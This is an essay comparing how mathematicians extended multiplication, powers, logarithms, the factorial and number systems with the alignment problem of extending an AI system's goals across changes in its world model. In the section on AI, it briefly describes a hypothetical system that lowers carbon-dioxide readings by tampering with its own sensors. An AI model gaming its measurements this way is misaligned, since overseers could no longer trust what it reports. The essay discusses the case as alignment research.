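# How mathematicians extended concepts to new domains, and what this suggests for extending values in AI systems

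## What it means to extend a concept to new cases

A concept's domain is the set of cases it applies to. Extending the concept means defining it on a larger domain so that it agrees with the old definition on the old cases. Children first learn multiplication as repeated addition: 5 × 3 is three fives added together. At that stage, the domain of multiplication is the counting numbers. The definition gives no meaning to 5 × (−2), since nobody can add together minus two fives. Mathematicians extended multiplication to cover such cases, and they have also extended powers, absolute value and the concept of number itself.

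Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, face a similar problem. People state a system's goal in terms of one model of the world. When the system's model changes, the goal as stated may no longer fit it. The mathematical cases come first because they are older and much better understood.

A problem of this kind has four parts: an old domain, a concept defined on it, a larger domain, and a list of preserved properties, which are laws or features of the old concept that the extended concept must keep. In an 1854 lecture, the German mathematician Richard Dedekind chose the preserved property for multiplication by negative numbers, as Bellomo recounts in *Domain Extension and Ideal Elements in Mathematics* (2021). He chose the law that one can multiply by a difference by multiplying by each part and subtracting, so 5 × (7 − 4) = 35 − 20. When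 the difference is positive, this is a fact about repeated addition. Dedekind declared the law valid for negative differences too, so 5 × (2 − 4) must equal 10 − 20, which means 5 × (−2) = −10. He said that without such a law, a definition that happened to work would be only "a lucky guess".

Wheeler (2025), in *Wittgenstein and concept-extension in mathematics*, passes on a warning from the philosopher Jim Conant that extending a concept is often less like adding a room to a house than like changing the layout. Wheeler thinks that some proofs do simply add to a concept, but others don't. Extending multiplication involves both adding and rearranging. Every old product keeps its value, but the law about differences starts as a consequence of repeated addition and ends up defining the operation.

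### Agreement on the old cases

The old cases alone don't determine how to extend a concept to new ones. Suppose we know only that a function has the values 1, 4 and 9 at 1, 2 and 3. The obvious formula, n², fits these values, but so does n² + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3), because the added product is zero at all three points. At 4 the product is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, so the first formula gives 16 and the second gives 22. If we multiply the product by a constant c, the value at 4 becomes 16 + 6c, which can be any number, depending on c.

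Knowing more values does not settle which rule is right. For any finite list of cases, adding a product with one factor per case gives a different rule that matches all of them. Even knowing the value at every whole number is not enough, since x² and x² + sin(πx) agree at every whole number but give 0.25 and 1.25 at one half. Most people still feel that 16 is the right answer at 4, because they add a requirement that does not come from the three known values, roughly that the rule should be simple.

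We can't avoid this choice by requiring an extension to preserve every truth about the original domain, as Bellomo shows with a counterexample. Doubling a whole number never gives 1, but people want fractions largely so that they can solve equations like 2x = 1. A rule that preserved every truth about whole numbers would therefore exclude fractions. Bellomo's formal version of Dedekind's idea preserves only general laws built from equations without any "not". This restriction is partly designed to make fractions count as a good extension, as they should. The philosopher Kenneth Manders, whose account Bellomo compares with Dedekind's, likewise holds that mathematicians almost always keep the old objects but sometimes have to give up old conditions on them.

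The traditional guide for this choice is the principle of permanence, due to the nineteenth-century mathematicians George Peacock and Hermann Hankel. According to this principle, the old laws should continue to hold when mathematicians extend a system. Hankel made exceptions to it, as Toader shows in *Hankel's principle as an anti-Kantian program* (2026), and later mathematicians disputed how strictly to read it.

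### One extension, many or none

A list of required properties can leave exactly one way to extend a function, infinitely many, or none. All three can happen with a function whose values at n = 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 4 and 9. If the function must be a polynomial (a sum of whole-number powers of n, each multiplied by a constant) with no power above the second, n² is the only candidate. The difference between two candidates would be a polynomial of the same kind that is zero at three points, and such a polynomial must be zero everywhere. If third powers are allowed, n² + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) fits for every constant c, so there are infinitely many candidates. If the function must be a straight line, there are none, because the values rise by 3 and then by 5.

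An extension is forced if it is the only one compatible with the properties we chose to preserve. A forced extension can still be wrong, because different properties can force different extensions. If we replace the polynomial requirement with a requirement that the function repeat every three steps, its value at 4 must equal its value at 1, which is 1 instead of 16. A proof of uniqueness therefore supports an extension only as far as we have good reasons to preserve those properties.

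Someone who is unhappy with the outcome can add a condition, drop a condition, split the concept, change the objects, or refuse to extend.

When there are too many possible extensions, it is natural to add a condition that rules some out, but the condition needs a justification independent of the answer it produces. Someone who rules out third powers only because doing so yields 16 has assumed that the answer is 16.

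When no extension satisfies every condition, it is natural to drop one. In 1843 the Irish mathematician William Rowan Hamilton was looking for a way to multiply lines in three-dimensional space. He hoped to keep both the distributive law, a(b + c) = ab + ac, and the commutative law, ab = ba. After repeated attempts failed, he gave up the commutative law and arrived at the quaternions, a number system with four components in which the order of multiplication matters.

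Splitting a concept makes sense when it turns out to have combined several things that people had no reason to separate. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives temperature as an example in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast. The everyday idea in "It feels hot today" split into the physicist's quantity, which relates energy to entropy, and the sensation, which belongs to neuroscience. Asking which of them is really temperature seems pointless unless a practical decision depends on the answer, such as how to set a thermostat for someone with a fever.

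Geometers extended the concept of a meeting point by changing the objects it applies to. Two lines that cross have a meeting point, but parallel lines do not. To give every pair of lines in a plane a meeting point, geometers enlarged the plane by adding "points at infinity" where parallel lines meet. Redefining "meeting point" would not have worked, because the original plane contains no point that lies on both parallel lines.

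The last response is to refuse to extend the concept. The German mathematician Hermann Schubert granted that quaternions were valuable in geometry and mechanics, but denied that they were numbers, because the rules of arithmetic do not hold for them unconditionally. Hamilton and Schubert disagreed about whether numbers must obey the commutative law, not about any theorem.

Outside mathematics, it can be harder to tell whether a concept no longer extends to new cases. Armstrong says in the AXRP interview that the ancient Greek elements have no real successor in modern physics, although the prediction that a rock tossed into a pond will fall carried over. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that people still talk about air and fire and mostly agree on what is air and what is water. Armstrong replied by asking about earth, and whether the stuff around another planet is air. Both have a point, because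 the everyday words work in an everyday domain and Armstrong's questions enlarge that domain.

### Why AI raises the question

An AI system that plans ahead uses a model of the world, and its designers may state its goal in terms of things in that model. If the system replaces the model with a better one, the goal may not be well-defined in the new model, as de Blanc pointed out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). The system then cannot plan towards the goal until something settles what the goal means there. An ontological shift is a change in the basic kinds of things an agent's model contains.

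The LessWrong article *ontology identification* discusses the goal of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond, a goal chosen because it is easy to define. Diamond here means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. This definition applies directly in a model whose basic objects are atoms. If the basic objects are instead protons, neutrons and electrons, the model has no "carbon atom" object, so applying the definition requires a rule for which arrangements of particles count as carbon atoms.

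Armstrong's term "model splintering" is broader. It means the breakdown of features or concepts when one world model replaces another. Armstrong places the cases on a continuum, from ontological shifts at one end to the question of whether a repainted car is still a car at the other. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept sensibly across such a breakdown. When people have stated goals or values in terms of the concept, this is called value extrapolation. The extension may have to be large; *Concept Extrapolation*, a sequence of posts on the Alignment Forum, mentions the task of defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields.

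*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Armstrong's group, uses the definition of death as an example. In its short history, which leaves out much of the medicine and law, people before the twentieth century identified death with the heart stopping. A stopped heart was easy to check for, and it coincided with the other features of death, since the person never responded again and the brain began to decay. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart during operations that the patient survived, and the general definition changed to the loss of brain function. A police AI trained on the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. If doctors one day learn to rebuild brains, the definition will have to change again.

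Definitions of death have the same structure as the two formulas. "The heart has stopped" and "the brain has permanently ceased to function" agree on practically every case in the old domain, but they disagree on newer ones. A transplant patient whose heart has been removed is dead by the first definition and alive by the second. The reverse is true of a patient with no brain function whose heart keeps beating on a ventilator. People could not choose between the definitions using the old cases alone. They had to decide that preserving a property such as "the dead do not recover" mattered more to the concept than the heartbeat did.

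An old definition can also give wrong answers in new cases, which is more worrying for AI than giving none. Repeated addition gives no answer for minus two fives, so the need for an extension is obvious. The heartbeat test, however, still gives answers for transplant patients, and they are wrong. Similarly, a system with an undefined goal, as in De Blanc's example, cannot plan, while one whose goal is well defined but outdated can keep pursuing it.

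A change in the system's own abilities can bring this about, even if nothing outside it changes. Franklin and colleagues describe an AI whose goal is to minimise atmospheric carbon dioxide, as measured by a network of sensors. While the AI can affect the readings only by affecting the air, "less carbon dioxide" and "lower readings" are in practice the same goal. Once it can tamper with the sensors, they are different goals, and its original instructions fit both.

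Filan raised a purer version of the difficulty with Armstrong. If somebody wants a high bank balance, everything they have done so far also fits the hypothesis that they want a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one after that. This is the same problem as the formula that gives 22, applied to wants instead of numbers. Armstrong's answer was to ignore such reversals unless there is evidence for them, for example that the person has talked of cashing out on a certain date. This in effect adds a sensible condition, but it would help little with the death example, where both candidates are natural and neither contains an unexplained reversal.

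Machine learning engineers already know a related problem, distribution shift, in which a system meets data whose statistics differ from those of its training data. Franklin and colleagues relate model splintering to distribution shift and call continual retraining during deployment essential. *The Specification Trap* (2025) distinguishes shifts in statistics, which retraining can in principle correct, from changes in the concepts themselves. It argues that once AI systems produce misinformation, "helpfulness" is no longer the same concept as before, and that "safety" changes its meaning when AI systems write code that other AI systems run. On this account, deployment itself creates the new domain, so capable systems would face the problem routinely.

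We can't tell from a few examples whether "helpfulness" has become a different concept or is the same concept with harder cases. Hamilton and Schubert disagreed about this sort of question. The death example does give the argument some support, because retraining by example needs labels, and nobody can label the transplant patient "alive" or "dead" without first extending the concept.

The analogy between mathematics and values still has to be tested, but some of it looks promising. Franklin and colleagues describe concept extrapolation as preserving as much of a concept's meaning as possible, which is similar to the principle of permanence. Armstrong's favourite example of people successfully extending a value is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which went far beyond what its writers intended.

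But Franklin and colleagues also hold that only concepts with a mathematical formulation are immune to splintering, because every other concept is a collection of features that happen to go together. If so, the mathematical cases come from the one area where splintering is least severe. Even a mathematical concept is immune only after someone has picked a formula, since more than one formula fits 1, 4 and 9. Armstrong points out that values bring a further complication, because we judge whether an extension has gone well by using values that also need extending. Armstrong sees no theory that guarantees either success or failure, and regards the question as far more experimental than theoretical.

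## Exponentiation: from repeated multiplication to complex and matrix powers

The power 2^5 began as shorthand for 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2. The exponent counts factors, so it has to be a counting number, and the definition gives no meaning to 2^0, 2^(−3) or 2^(1/2). Since m factors followed by n more make m + n factors, a^(m+n) = a^m · a^n. Mathematicians extended powers mainly by preserving this law. For a positive base, the law determines a single value for every fractional exponent but allows infinitely many ways to extend powers to all real exponents. For matrices, mathematicians had to restrict the law.

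### Zero, negative and fractional exponents

For a positive base a, the law requires a^0 · a^3 = a^3, so a^0 must be 1. It then requires a^(−3) · a^3 = a^0 = 1, so a^(−3) must be 1/a^3. The original definition would have been a poor guide to a^0, because "no factors" suggests 0 at least as strongly as 1.

For the exponent 1/2, the law gives 9^(1/2) · 9^(1/2) = 9, so 9^(1/2) could be 3 or −3. The law rules out −3 only if we also want 9^(1/4) to be real, because 9^(1/2) is then the square of a real number and can't be negative. By the same reasoning, a^(p/q) must be the positive number whose qth power is a^p. According to a University of Waterloo page on exponentiation, mathematicians extended powers more because there was almost only one way to keep the important properties than because the original definition made sense for new exponents.

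### Real exponents and wild solutions

The number √2 is not a fraction, and the law does not connect 2^√2 to any power we already know. We could declare that 2^√2 is 8. The law would then give 2^(p + q√2) = 2^p · 8^q for all fractions p and q, without contradiction, because a number can be written as p + q√2 in at most one way. But exponents that are close together could then give very different powers. For example, 17 − 12√2 is about 0.029, and 2 raised to it would be 2^17/8^12, or 1/524,288, while 2^0.02 and 2^0.03 are about 1.014 and 1.021.

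To assign a value to every real exponent in this way, we need a Hamel basis, a set of real numbers from which we can build every real number in exactly one way by adding finitely many rational multiples. Georg Hamel proved in 1905 that such a basis exists (Boros and Daróczy, 2006). He was studying the equation f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), which is what the law of exponents becomes when we take logarithms. Its obvious solutions are the straight lines f(x) = cx. A Hamel basis gives all the others too, because we can choose any values for the basis members and the equation determines the rest. Math Counterexamples' *A discontinuous additive map* gives a simple example, in which f(x) is the sum of the rational coefficients used to build x. This function takes more than one value, all of them rational, so it cannot be continuous. The proof that a basis exists uses the axiom of choice, which allows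 infinitely many arbitrary choices at once, and gives no formula for the basis.

A small extra condition removes all the wild solutions. If 2^x has to increase with x, then 2^√2 must lie between 2^1.41 and 2^1.42, or between 2.657 and 2.676, and further decimals of √2 narrow the gap to a single number, about 2.665. USC's *Summary of the Cauchy Functional Equation* (2024) lists several conditions, each of which leaves only straight lines: continuity everywhere (Cauchy, 1821), continuity at a single point (Darboux, 1875), being monotonic on some interval, being bounded on some interval, and Lebesgue measurability (Banach and Sierpiński, 1920), a technical condition that practically every function in ordinary work satisfies. Aczél and Erdős point out in *The non-existence of a Hamel-basis and the general solution* that Darboux also showed it is enough for f to be non-negative for small positive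 x.

Mathematicians call such requirements regularity conditions. They can preserve properties the function already had on the fractions, such as 2^x increasing with x. There, this property follows from the law, but on the real numbers it has to be required separately. The usual definition of 2^√2 is so secure because several weak and different conditions each lead to the same answer. For example, someone who sees no reason to demand continuity can demand boundedness instead.

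### Negative bases

The law requires (−8)^(1/2) to be a number whose square is −8, but no real number has a negative square. So under this law, a negative base cannot have a real power for every fractional exponent. If we allow only the fractions for which a real root exists, the value can depend on how we write the fraction. Since (−2)³ = −8, it is natural to set (−8)^(1/3) = −2. But 1/3 equals 2/6, and if we read the exponent 2/6 as "square, then take the sixth root", (−8)^(2/6) is the sixth root of 64, which is 2, not −2.

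Euler's 1749 memoir *On the controversy between Messrs. Leibniz and Bernoulli concerning logarithms* deals with a simpler version of this problem. Writing a as a^(2/2), or √(a²), seems to allow a = −a. Euler avoided this by reducing the fraction to lowest terms before evaluating the power. This also works for −8 if we admit only exponents whose denominators are odd in lowest terms. The law then holds for all the admitted exponents, but many others are excluded, so (−8)^(1/3) exists while (−8)^(33/100) does not. The values also jump between nearby exponents. The exponent 334/1001 is very close to 1/3, but its numerator is even, so the power is about +2.001 instead of −2. We therefore can't use continuity to define the real powers of −8, as we did for 2.

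### Complex exponents and the logarithms of negative numbers

Complex numbers, which have the form x + iy with i² = −1, supply the missing roots. For the base e, about 2.718, mathematicians extend powers to complex exponents through the series e^z = 1 + z + z²/2! + z³/3! + …. The series agrees with the old powers when z is real, and we can also put complex numbers into it because it uses only addition, multiplication and division by whole numbers. Setting z = iθ gives e^(iθ) = cos θ + i sin θ, with angles in radians. Hence e^(iπ) = −1 and e^(2πi) = 1.

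The law e^(z+w) = e^z · e^w still holds, but the law and continuity together no longer single out this extension. The rule e^(x+iy) = e^x, which ignores the imaginary part, is also continuous, obeys the law and agrees with every real power of e. Excluding it takes a stronger condition than continuity, and holomorphy, which means having a derivative in the complex sense, is enough. Silver (2026), in *Beyond Popular Science*, notes that a holomorphic function that turns sums into products, and is never zero, must have the form e^(λz). Agreement with the real powers then makes λ equal to 1.

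The reverse operation, the logarithm, is harder to extend. The logarithm of x is the exponent y for which e^y = x, and it turns products into sums: log(ab) = log a + log b. Gottfried Leibniz and Johann Bernoulli argued in letters about what the logarithm of a negative number should be. Bernoulli held that log(−a) = log a. His best argument was that (−a)² = a², so 2 log(−a) = 2 log a, and halving both sides gives the result. Leibniz held that the logarithm of a negative number is imaginary, because no real power of e is negative.

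Euler found that both views led to contradictions. Bernoulli's argument also works with fourth powers. Since i^4 = 1, it gives 4 log i = log 1 = 0, so log i = 0. But Bernoulli had discovered a relation between the circle and imaginary logarithms that amounts to log i = iπ/2. On Leibniz's view, log(−1) is a nonzero imaginary number. Twice that number must also be nonzero, but it equals log((−1)²) = log 1, which everyone took to be 0.

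Euler resolved this by questioning an assumption both men had made "almost without noticing it", that each number has only one logarithm. Square roots have two values and cube roots have three. Euler obtained the logarithm from an nth root with n infinitely large, so he concluded that it must have infinitely many values. In modern terms, adding 2πi to an exponent of e doesn't change the result, because e^(2πi) = 1. The logarithms of 1 are therefore 0, ±2πi, ±4πi and so on, and those of −1 are ±πi, ±3πi, ±5πi and so on. Doubling any logarithm of −1 gives a logarithm of 1, as Bernoulli's argument requires, but no logarithm of −1 is a logarithm of 1.

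Bernoulli's argument in fact proves that three properties of logarithms cannot all hold for negative numbers: each number has one logarithm, the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and e^(log x) = x. The first two give 2 log(−1) = log 1 = 0, so log(−1) = 0. But then e^(log(−1)) = e^0 = 1, not −1. Bernoulli kept the first two properties and gave up the third. Leibniz kept the first and third and, without meaning to, gave up the product law. Euler gave up single values, the only one of the three properties that neither side had thought to defend.

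Bernoulli's choice has some merit. The function log|x|, which ignores the sign, obeys the product law for all non-zero numbers, and calculus students still use it to integrate 1/x. Jean d'Alembert also held that log(−x) = log x and debated the matter with Euler at length, according to Bradley's *The Nodding Sphere and the Bird's Beak*. Euler rejected the view because it conflicts with the established value of log i. That objection would not persuade someone interested only in real numbers.

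Euler's solution also changed what an equation between logarithms means. Doubling each logarithm of 1 gives 0, ±4πi, ±8πi and so on, which is only every other logarithm of 1. To get them all, we have to add two logarithms of 1 chosen independently. So log(z²) equals log z + log z if each log z may take a different value, but it does not equal 2 log z, which doubles a single value. *The Exponential Versus the Complex Power ez Function Revisited* (Sánchez-Ruiz, Legua and colleagues, 2025) still warns readers about this difference.

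### Choosing one value of a complex power

For any non-zero complex number z, mathematicians define z^w as e^(w log z), so each value of log z gives a value of z^w. The logarithms of i are i(π/2 + 2πk), where k is any integer. Since i × i = −1, multiplying these by the exponent i gives real numbers, so the values of i^i, e^(−π/2 − 2πk), are all real. They are about 0.208 for k = 0, 0.00039 for k = 1 and 111.3 for k = −1, and each is about 535 times the value for the next higher k.

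In 1827 the Danish mathematician Thomas Clausen published a paradox that arises from losing track of these values. It starts from the true equation e = e^(1+2πi). Replacing the e on the right-hand side with e^(1+2πi) gives e = (e^(1+2πi))^(1+2πi). Applying the familiar rule (a^b)^c = a^(bc) then gives e = e^(1+4πi−4π²). Since e^(4πi) = 1, this becomes e = e^(1−4π²), which means e^(−4π²) = 1, but e^(−4π²) is about 7 × 10^(−18).

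The mistake is multiplying the exponents. The number e^(1+2πi) is just e, and to raise e to a power we must first choose one of its logarithms. If we choose 1, then e to the power 1 + 2πi is e, and there is no paradox. Multiplying the exponents amounts to switching to the logarithm 1 + 2πi halfway through the calculation. Aslaksen's *Multiple-valued complex functions and computer algebra* gives the exact correction. If n is the number of times we must subtract 2π from the imaginary part of z to bring it into the interval (−π, π], then (e^z)^w = e^(zw) · e^(−2πinw). In Clausen's case n = 1 and w = 1 + 2πi, so the correction is e^(4π²), which is the factor missing from the paradoxical result.

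Mathematicians usually get a single answer by using the principal value, which means always choosing the logarithm whose imaginary part is greater than −π and at most π. The principal value of i^i is about 0.208. This choice again gives one output for each input, and it agrees with the old logarithm on the positive numbers. Calculators and software need a convention like this.

One drawback is that the product law fails for some pairs of numbers. The principal logarithms of −1 and i are πi and πi/2, which add up to 3πi/2, but the principal logarithm of their product, −i, is −πi/2. Sánchez-Ruiz and colleagues give a different interval for which the law holds for this product but fails for another factorisation of −i. No interval makes the law hold for every product, because Bernoulli's argument applies to every single-valued choice. The principal logarithm is also discontinuous, jumping by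 2πi across the negative real axis.

Another drawback is that the extension can change an answer even for someone who wanted only real numbers. The principal value of (−8)^(1/3) is 1 + i√3, not −2. Sánchez-Ruiz and colleagues used Mathematica to compute (−1)^(1/5) and got about 0.809 + 0.588i, although −1 is also a fifth root of −1. The extension therefore fails the standard of agreement with the old cases if those cases include the real odd roots of negative numbers.

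Laws that hold for positive numbers can also cause errors in software when applied to complex numbers. For example, applying √(zw) = √z · √w to z = w = −1 gives 1 = i · i = −1. Aslaksen suggests testing software on such cases. A good program should simplify √(z²) to z when z is known to be positive, but not when z may be complex. The user therefore has to specify the variable's domain, which someone working only with positive numbers never has to consider.

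### Matrix exponents

A 2 × 2 matrix is a grid of four numbers that describes a transformation of the plane. Multiplying two matrices corresponds to applying one transformation after the other, so the order can matter. To define e^M for a matrix M, mathematicians put M into the same series, with the identity matrix I (the transformation that changes nothing) in place of 1.

Let A = [[0,1],[0,0]] and B = [[0,0],[1,0]], written row by row. Both A² and B² are zero, so the series stops early and e^A = I + A = [[1,1],[0,1]], while e^B = I + B = [[1,0],[1,1]]. The sum A + B is [[0,1],[1,0]], whose square is I, so its series never stops. It splits into the even terms 1 + 1/2 + 1/24 + …, which add up to about 1.543, and the odd terms 1 + 1/6 + 1/120 + …, which add up to about 1.175. The results are:

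| Expression | Value |
|---|---|
| e^A · e^B | [[2, 1], [1, 1]] |
| e^B · e^A | [[1, 1], [1, 2]] |
| e^(A+B) | about [[1.543, 1.175], [1.175, 1.543]] |

All three differ, so the law e^(A+B) = e^A · e^B fails. The reason is in the second-order terms, where expanding (A + B)²/2 gives the cross terms (AB + BA)/2, but multiplying the two series gives AB. These are equal only when AB = BA, and here AB = [[1,0],[0,0]] while BA = [[0,0],[0,1]]. As Silver notes, the law holds whenever the two exponents commute. It therefore holds for two multiples of the same matrix.

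Mathematicians could have kept the law for all 2 × 2 matrices by defining the exponential of a matrix as e^(s/2) · I, where s is the sum of the two entries on the main diagonal. This definition is continuous and agrees with the old exponential on multiples of I, which behave just like ordinary numbers. But it gives the same result, I, for A, B and the zero matrix, so it loses nearly everything that distinguishes one matrix from another. The series does much more. In particular, e^(tM) describes how a system evolves over a time t when M gives its rate of change, just as the ordinary exponential describes growth at a constant rate. The law had determined every extension up to fractional exponents, but for matrices mathematicians chose the more useful definition and kept the law only for matrices that commute.

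### The factorial

The factorial n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, so 4! = 24. Like a power, it is first defined as a product of a whole number of factors, and it obeys a law that suggests how to extend it: n! = n · (n−1)!. The standard extension is the gamma function Γ, for which Γ(n+1) = n!, though the shift by one is only a convention. For positive x, Γ(x) is the integral of t^(x−1) · e^(−t) over t from 0 to infinity, and satisfies Γ(1) = 1 and the recurrence Γ(x+1) = x · Γ(x).

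These two properties do not determine the function. Multiplying Γ(x) by 1 + c · sin 2πx, where c is a constant between −1 and 1, gives a function that also has both. The sine repeats every time x increases by 1, so the recurrence still holds, and it is zero at whole numbers, so the factorial values do not change. But with c = 0.5, the value at x = 1.25 rises by half, from about 0.906 to 1.360. Unlike the wild powers of 2, this new function is smooth.

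Other extensions of the factorial are just as easy to make. *A fresh look at Euler's limit formula for the gamma function* describes one that starts with the polynomial x(x−1)/2 + 1 between 0 and 1 and uses the recurrence to extend it to larger x. The resulting curve has a slope everywhere and gives 0.875 for the factorial of 1/2, while the gamma function gives about 0.886.

Harald Bohr and Johannes Mollerup proved in 1922 that Γ is the only positive function on the positive numbers that satisfies the recurrence, equals 1 at 1, and is log-convex, which means the slope of its logarithm never decreases.

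Finding f(1/2) shows how the proof works. By the recurrence, log f rises by log 9 between 9 and 10, and by log 10 between 10 and 11. If the slope of log f never decreases, then log f must rise by at least half of log 9 and at most half of log 10 between 10 and 10.5. So f(10.5) lies between 9! · √9 and 9! · √10, or between 1,088,640 and about 1,147,500. Dividing by 9.5, 8.5 and so on down to 0.5 gives f(1/2), which must lie between 1.703 and 1.795. If we start at 1,000 instead of 10, the bounds differ by only 0.05 per cent. As the starting point increases, they converge on a single value, √π, or about 1.772.

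There is reason to be suspicious of log-convexity. A critic could say that Bohr and Mollerup picked it because it yields Γ, like someone who rules out third powers in order to get 16. Euler had the gamma function in 1729, almost two centuries before the theorem, so mathematicians did not choose the function because it met the condition. The more familiar condition, ordinary convexity, requires the slope of f itself never to decrease, and it would not have been enough to single out Γ. With c = 0.01, the rival with the sine is still convex, though it fails to be log-convex near x = 3.25.

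One answer is that the factorial is already log-convex on its old domain. Going from (n−1)! to n! multiplies the value by n, and n keeps growing, so the logarithm rises in ever larger steps. Log-convexity is thus a feature of the old concept, as increasing with x was for powers of 2. This makes it reasonable to preserve, but doesn't show that we must. *Gamma and Factorial in the Monthly* (Borwein and Corless, 2017) discusses a history of the function by Philip Davis, who adds a historical reason, that at the turn of the century "convexity was in the mathematical air".

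Better support comes from conditions that lead to the same function but have little to do with convexity. In 1939 Helmut Wielandt replaced log-convexity with a condition on complex numbers. The function must be holomorphic wherever the real part of z is positive, and bounded where the real part lies between 1 and 2. The gamma function never exceeds 1 in absolute value in that strip, while the rival function with the sine grows without limit as the imaginary part increases. *A lesser-known characterization of the gamma function* (Cook, 2026) presents Wielandt's result alongside the Bohr–Mollerup theorem. Detlef Laugwitz and Bernd Rodewald instead required that, for very large n, the values (n+1)!, (n+2)! and so on behave approximately like a geometric sequence, a condition that goes back to Euler.

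The condition has also been fruitful. Emil Artin based a treatment of the gamma function on log-convexity in 1931, whereas most accounts present the theorem as a curiosity, according to a Mathematical Association of America review. Marichal and Zenaïdi (2022), in *A generalization of Bohr-Mollerup's theorem for higher order convex functions*, replaced the recurrence with a large family of similar equations and obtained counterparts of many classical formulas for Γ. A condition chosen only to produce one function would be unlikely to lead to such results.

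Not everyone accepts log-convexity as the right starting point. Pérez-Marco (2020), in *On the definition of Euler Gamma function*, thinks it is unnatural in complex analysis, where the gamma function has its most important uses. The paper also notes that Artin still relied on Euler's integral to show that a suitable function exists. Reinhold Remmert preferred Wielandt's condition for similar reasons. Pérez-Marco suggests that mathematicians may have neglected that condition because it does not carry over to the related "higher" gamma functions. All these conditions select the same function, so the disagreement is about which property best explains it.

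Preserving a different property would select a different function. The recurrence prevents Γ from having a finite value at 0, because Γ(1) = 0 · Γ(0) would then give 1 = 0, and Γ is infinite at the negative whole numbers too. Jacques Hadamard constructed a function that matches the factorials and is finite everywhere, but it does not satisfy the recurrence between whole numbers. Its value at 6.5 is about 280.3, while the recurrence would require 5.5 times its value at 5.5, which is about 297. Γ gives about 287.9 at 6.5. Borwein and Corless find the log-convexity theorem a compelling reason to prefer Γ, but they report that Davis thought the "real" reason was that the integral defining Γ keeps turning up in applications. Richard Askey said the same. On Davis and Askey's account, mathematicians already had good reason to use the gamma function, and log-convexity later gave them a neat way to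 single it out.

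## Number: from counting numbers to quaternions

Exponents such as −3, 1/2 and iπ require negative, fractional and complex numbers. Mathematicians obtained these by extending the concept of number, usually to give an answer to a calculation that had none. Each extension also lost some property of the earlier numbers. Few people now miss the properties lost early on, such as having a smallest number, but Hamilton's quaternions lost the commutative law (ab = ba), which most people had regarded as part of what multiplication is.

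### Negative numbers

Adding or multiplying two counting numbers always gives a counting number, but 3 − 5 has no answer among them. Zero and the negative numbers make every subtraction possible, but with them included there is no longer a smallest number, and a number is not always a count of things.

Dedekind's law for differences gave 5 × (−2) = −10. Similar reasoning settles the product of two negative numbers. By the distributive law, a × 0 = a × (0 + 0) = a × 0 + a × 0, and subtracting a × 0 from both sides shows that a × 0 = 0. Now multiply −1 by 1 + (−1), which is zero:

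0 = (−1)(1 + (−1)) = (−1)(1) + (−1)(−1) = −1 + (−1)(−1)

By the distributive law, (−1)(1 + (−1)) = (−1)(1) + (−1)(−1), which simplifies to 0 = −1 + (−1)(−1). Adding 1 to both sides gives (−1)(−1) = 1. If the product were −1 instead, the right-hand side of the first equation would be −2 while the left-hand side would still be 0, and the distributive law would fail.

Antoine Arnauld, a seventeenth-century French theologian and mathematician, objected that ratios don't make sense with negative numbers. Dividing 1 by −1 gives −1, and so does dividing −1 by 1, so 1 : −1 = −1 : 1. But 1 is greater than −1, so the ratio of a greater number to a smaller one equals the ratio of the smaller to the greater. This never happens with positive numbers. For example, 6 : 3 equals 4 : 2 but not 2 : 4.

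Arnauld was right that a familiar property of ratios fails for negative numbers. For positive numbers, a : b equals c : d exactly when ad = bc, and if the first number is greater in one of two equal ratios, it is also greater in the other. With negative numbers, the test ad = bc still works, but the rule about order fails. The ratios 1 : −1 and −1 : 1 are equal, since 1 × 1 = (−1)(−1), yet the greater number comes first in one and second in the other. Mathematicians kept the test and gave up the rule about order. They also had to restrict the law that multiplying both sides of an inequality by the same number preserves its direction, because multiplying by a negative number reverses it. For example, 2 is less than 3, but −2 is greater than −3.

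### Fractions and division by zero

With fractions, 2 ÷ 3 has an answer, as does every other division except division by zero. But a number no longer has a next one, because there is always another fraction between any two.

Suppose 1 ÷ 0 were some number q. Division undoes multiplication, so q × 0 would have to be 1. But q × 0 = 0, so 1 = 0, and every number x would equal x × 1 = x × 0 = 0. The usual laws allow division by zero only in a system whose single member is zero. 0 ÷ 0 has the opposite problem, because every number q satisfies q × 0 = 0 and the laws give no reason to prefer one answer to another.

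Mathematicians therefore don't extend division to zero if division must still undo multiplication. Without that requirement, 1/0 can have a value. In some branches of geometry and analysis, mathematicians add a point ∞ and set 1/0 = ∞, but leave 0 × ∞ undefined. The proof-checking software Lean sets 1/0 to 0, which causes no contradiction because its rule that (a/b) × b = a applies only when b is not zero.

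### Real and complex numbers

No fraction squared equals 2. The real numbers, which include every infinite decimal, fill this gap and all similar ones. But the extension loses a property of the fractions, which mathematicians can arrange in one endless sequence that eventually reaches each of them. Georg Cantor proved that no sequence contains all the real numbers.

The complex numbers add i, with i² = −1. Every polynomial equation then has a solution, but the numbers can no longer be ordered in a way that respects arithmetic. In such an order, exactly one of x and −x is positive whenever x is not zero, and sums and products of positive numbers are positive. Since x² = (−x)², every non-zero square is the square of a positive number, and so is positive. Then 1 = 1² and −1 = i² would both be positive, which contradicts the rule that only one of x and −x is.

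We can still order complex numbers as a dictionary orders words, by real part first, and by imaginary part when the real parts are equal. This order is compatible with addition but not multiplication, since i comes after 0 but i × i = −1 comes before it. The German mathematician Alfred Pringsheim ordered the real and imaginary numbers this way, with every positive imaginary number between 0 and all the positive real numbers, but Toader notes that he offered the order only as a formal possibility.

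Complex numbers arguably broke some laws of arithmetic before quaternions, the usual example of an extension that does so. Toader (2026), in *Peacock's Principle as a Conservative Strategy*, quotes the philosopher Mic Detlefsen's remark that complex numbers violate conditions with "some right to be regarded as standard arithmetic laws". The laws of order seem a good candidate.

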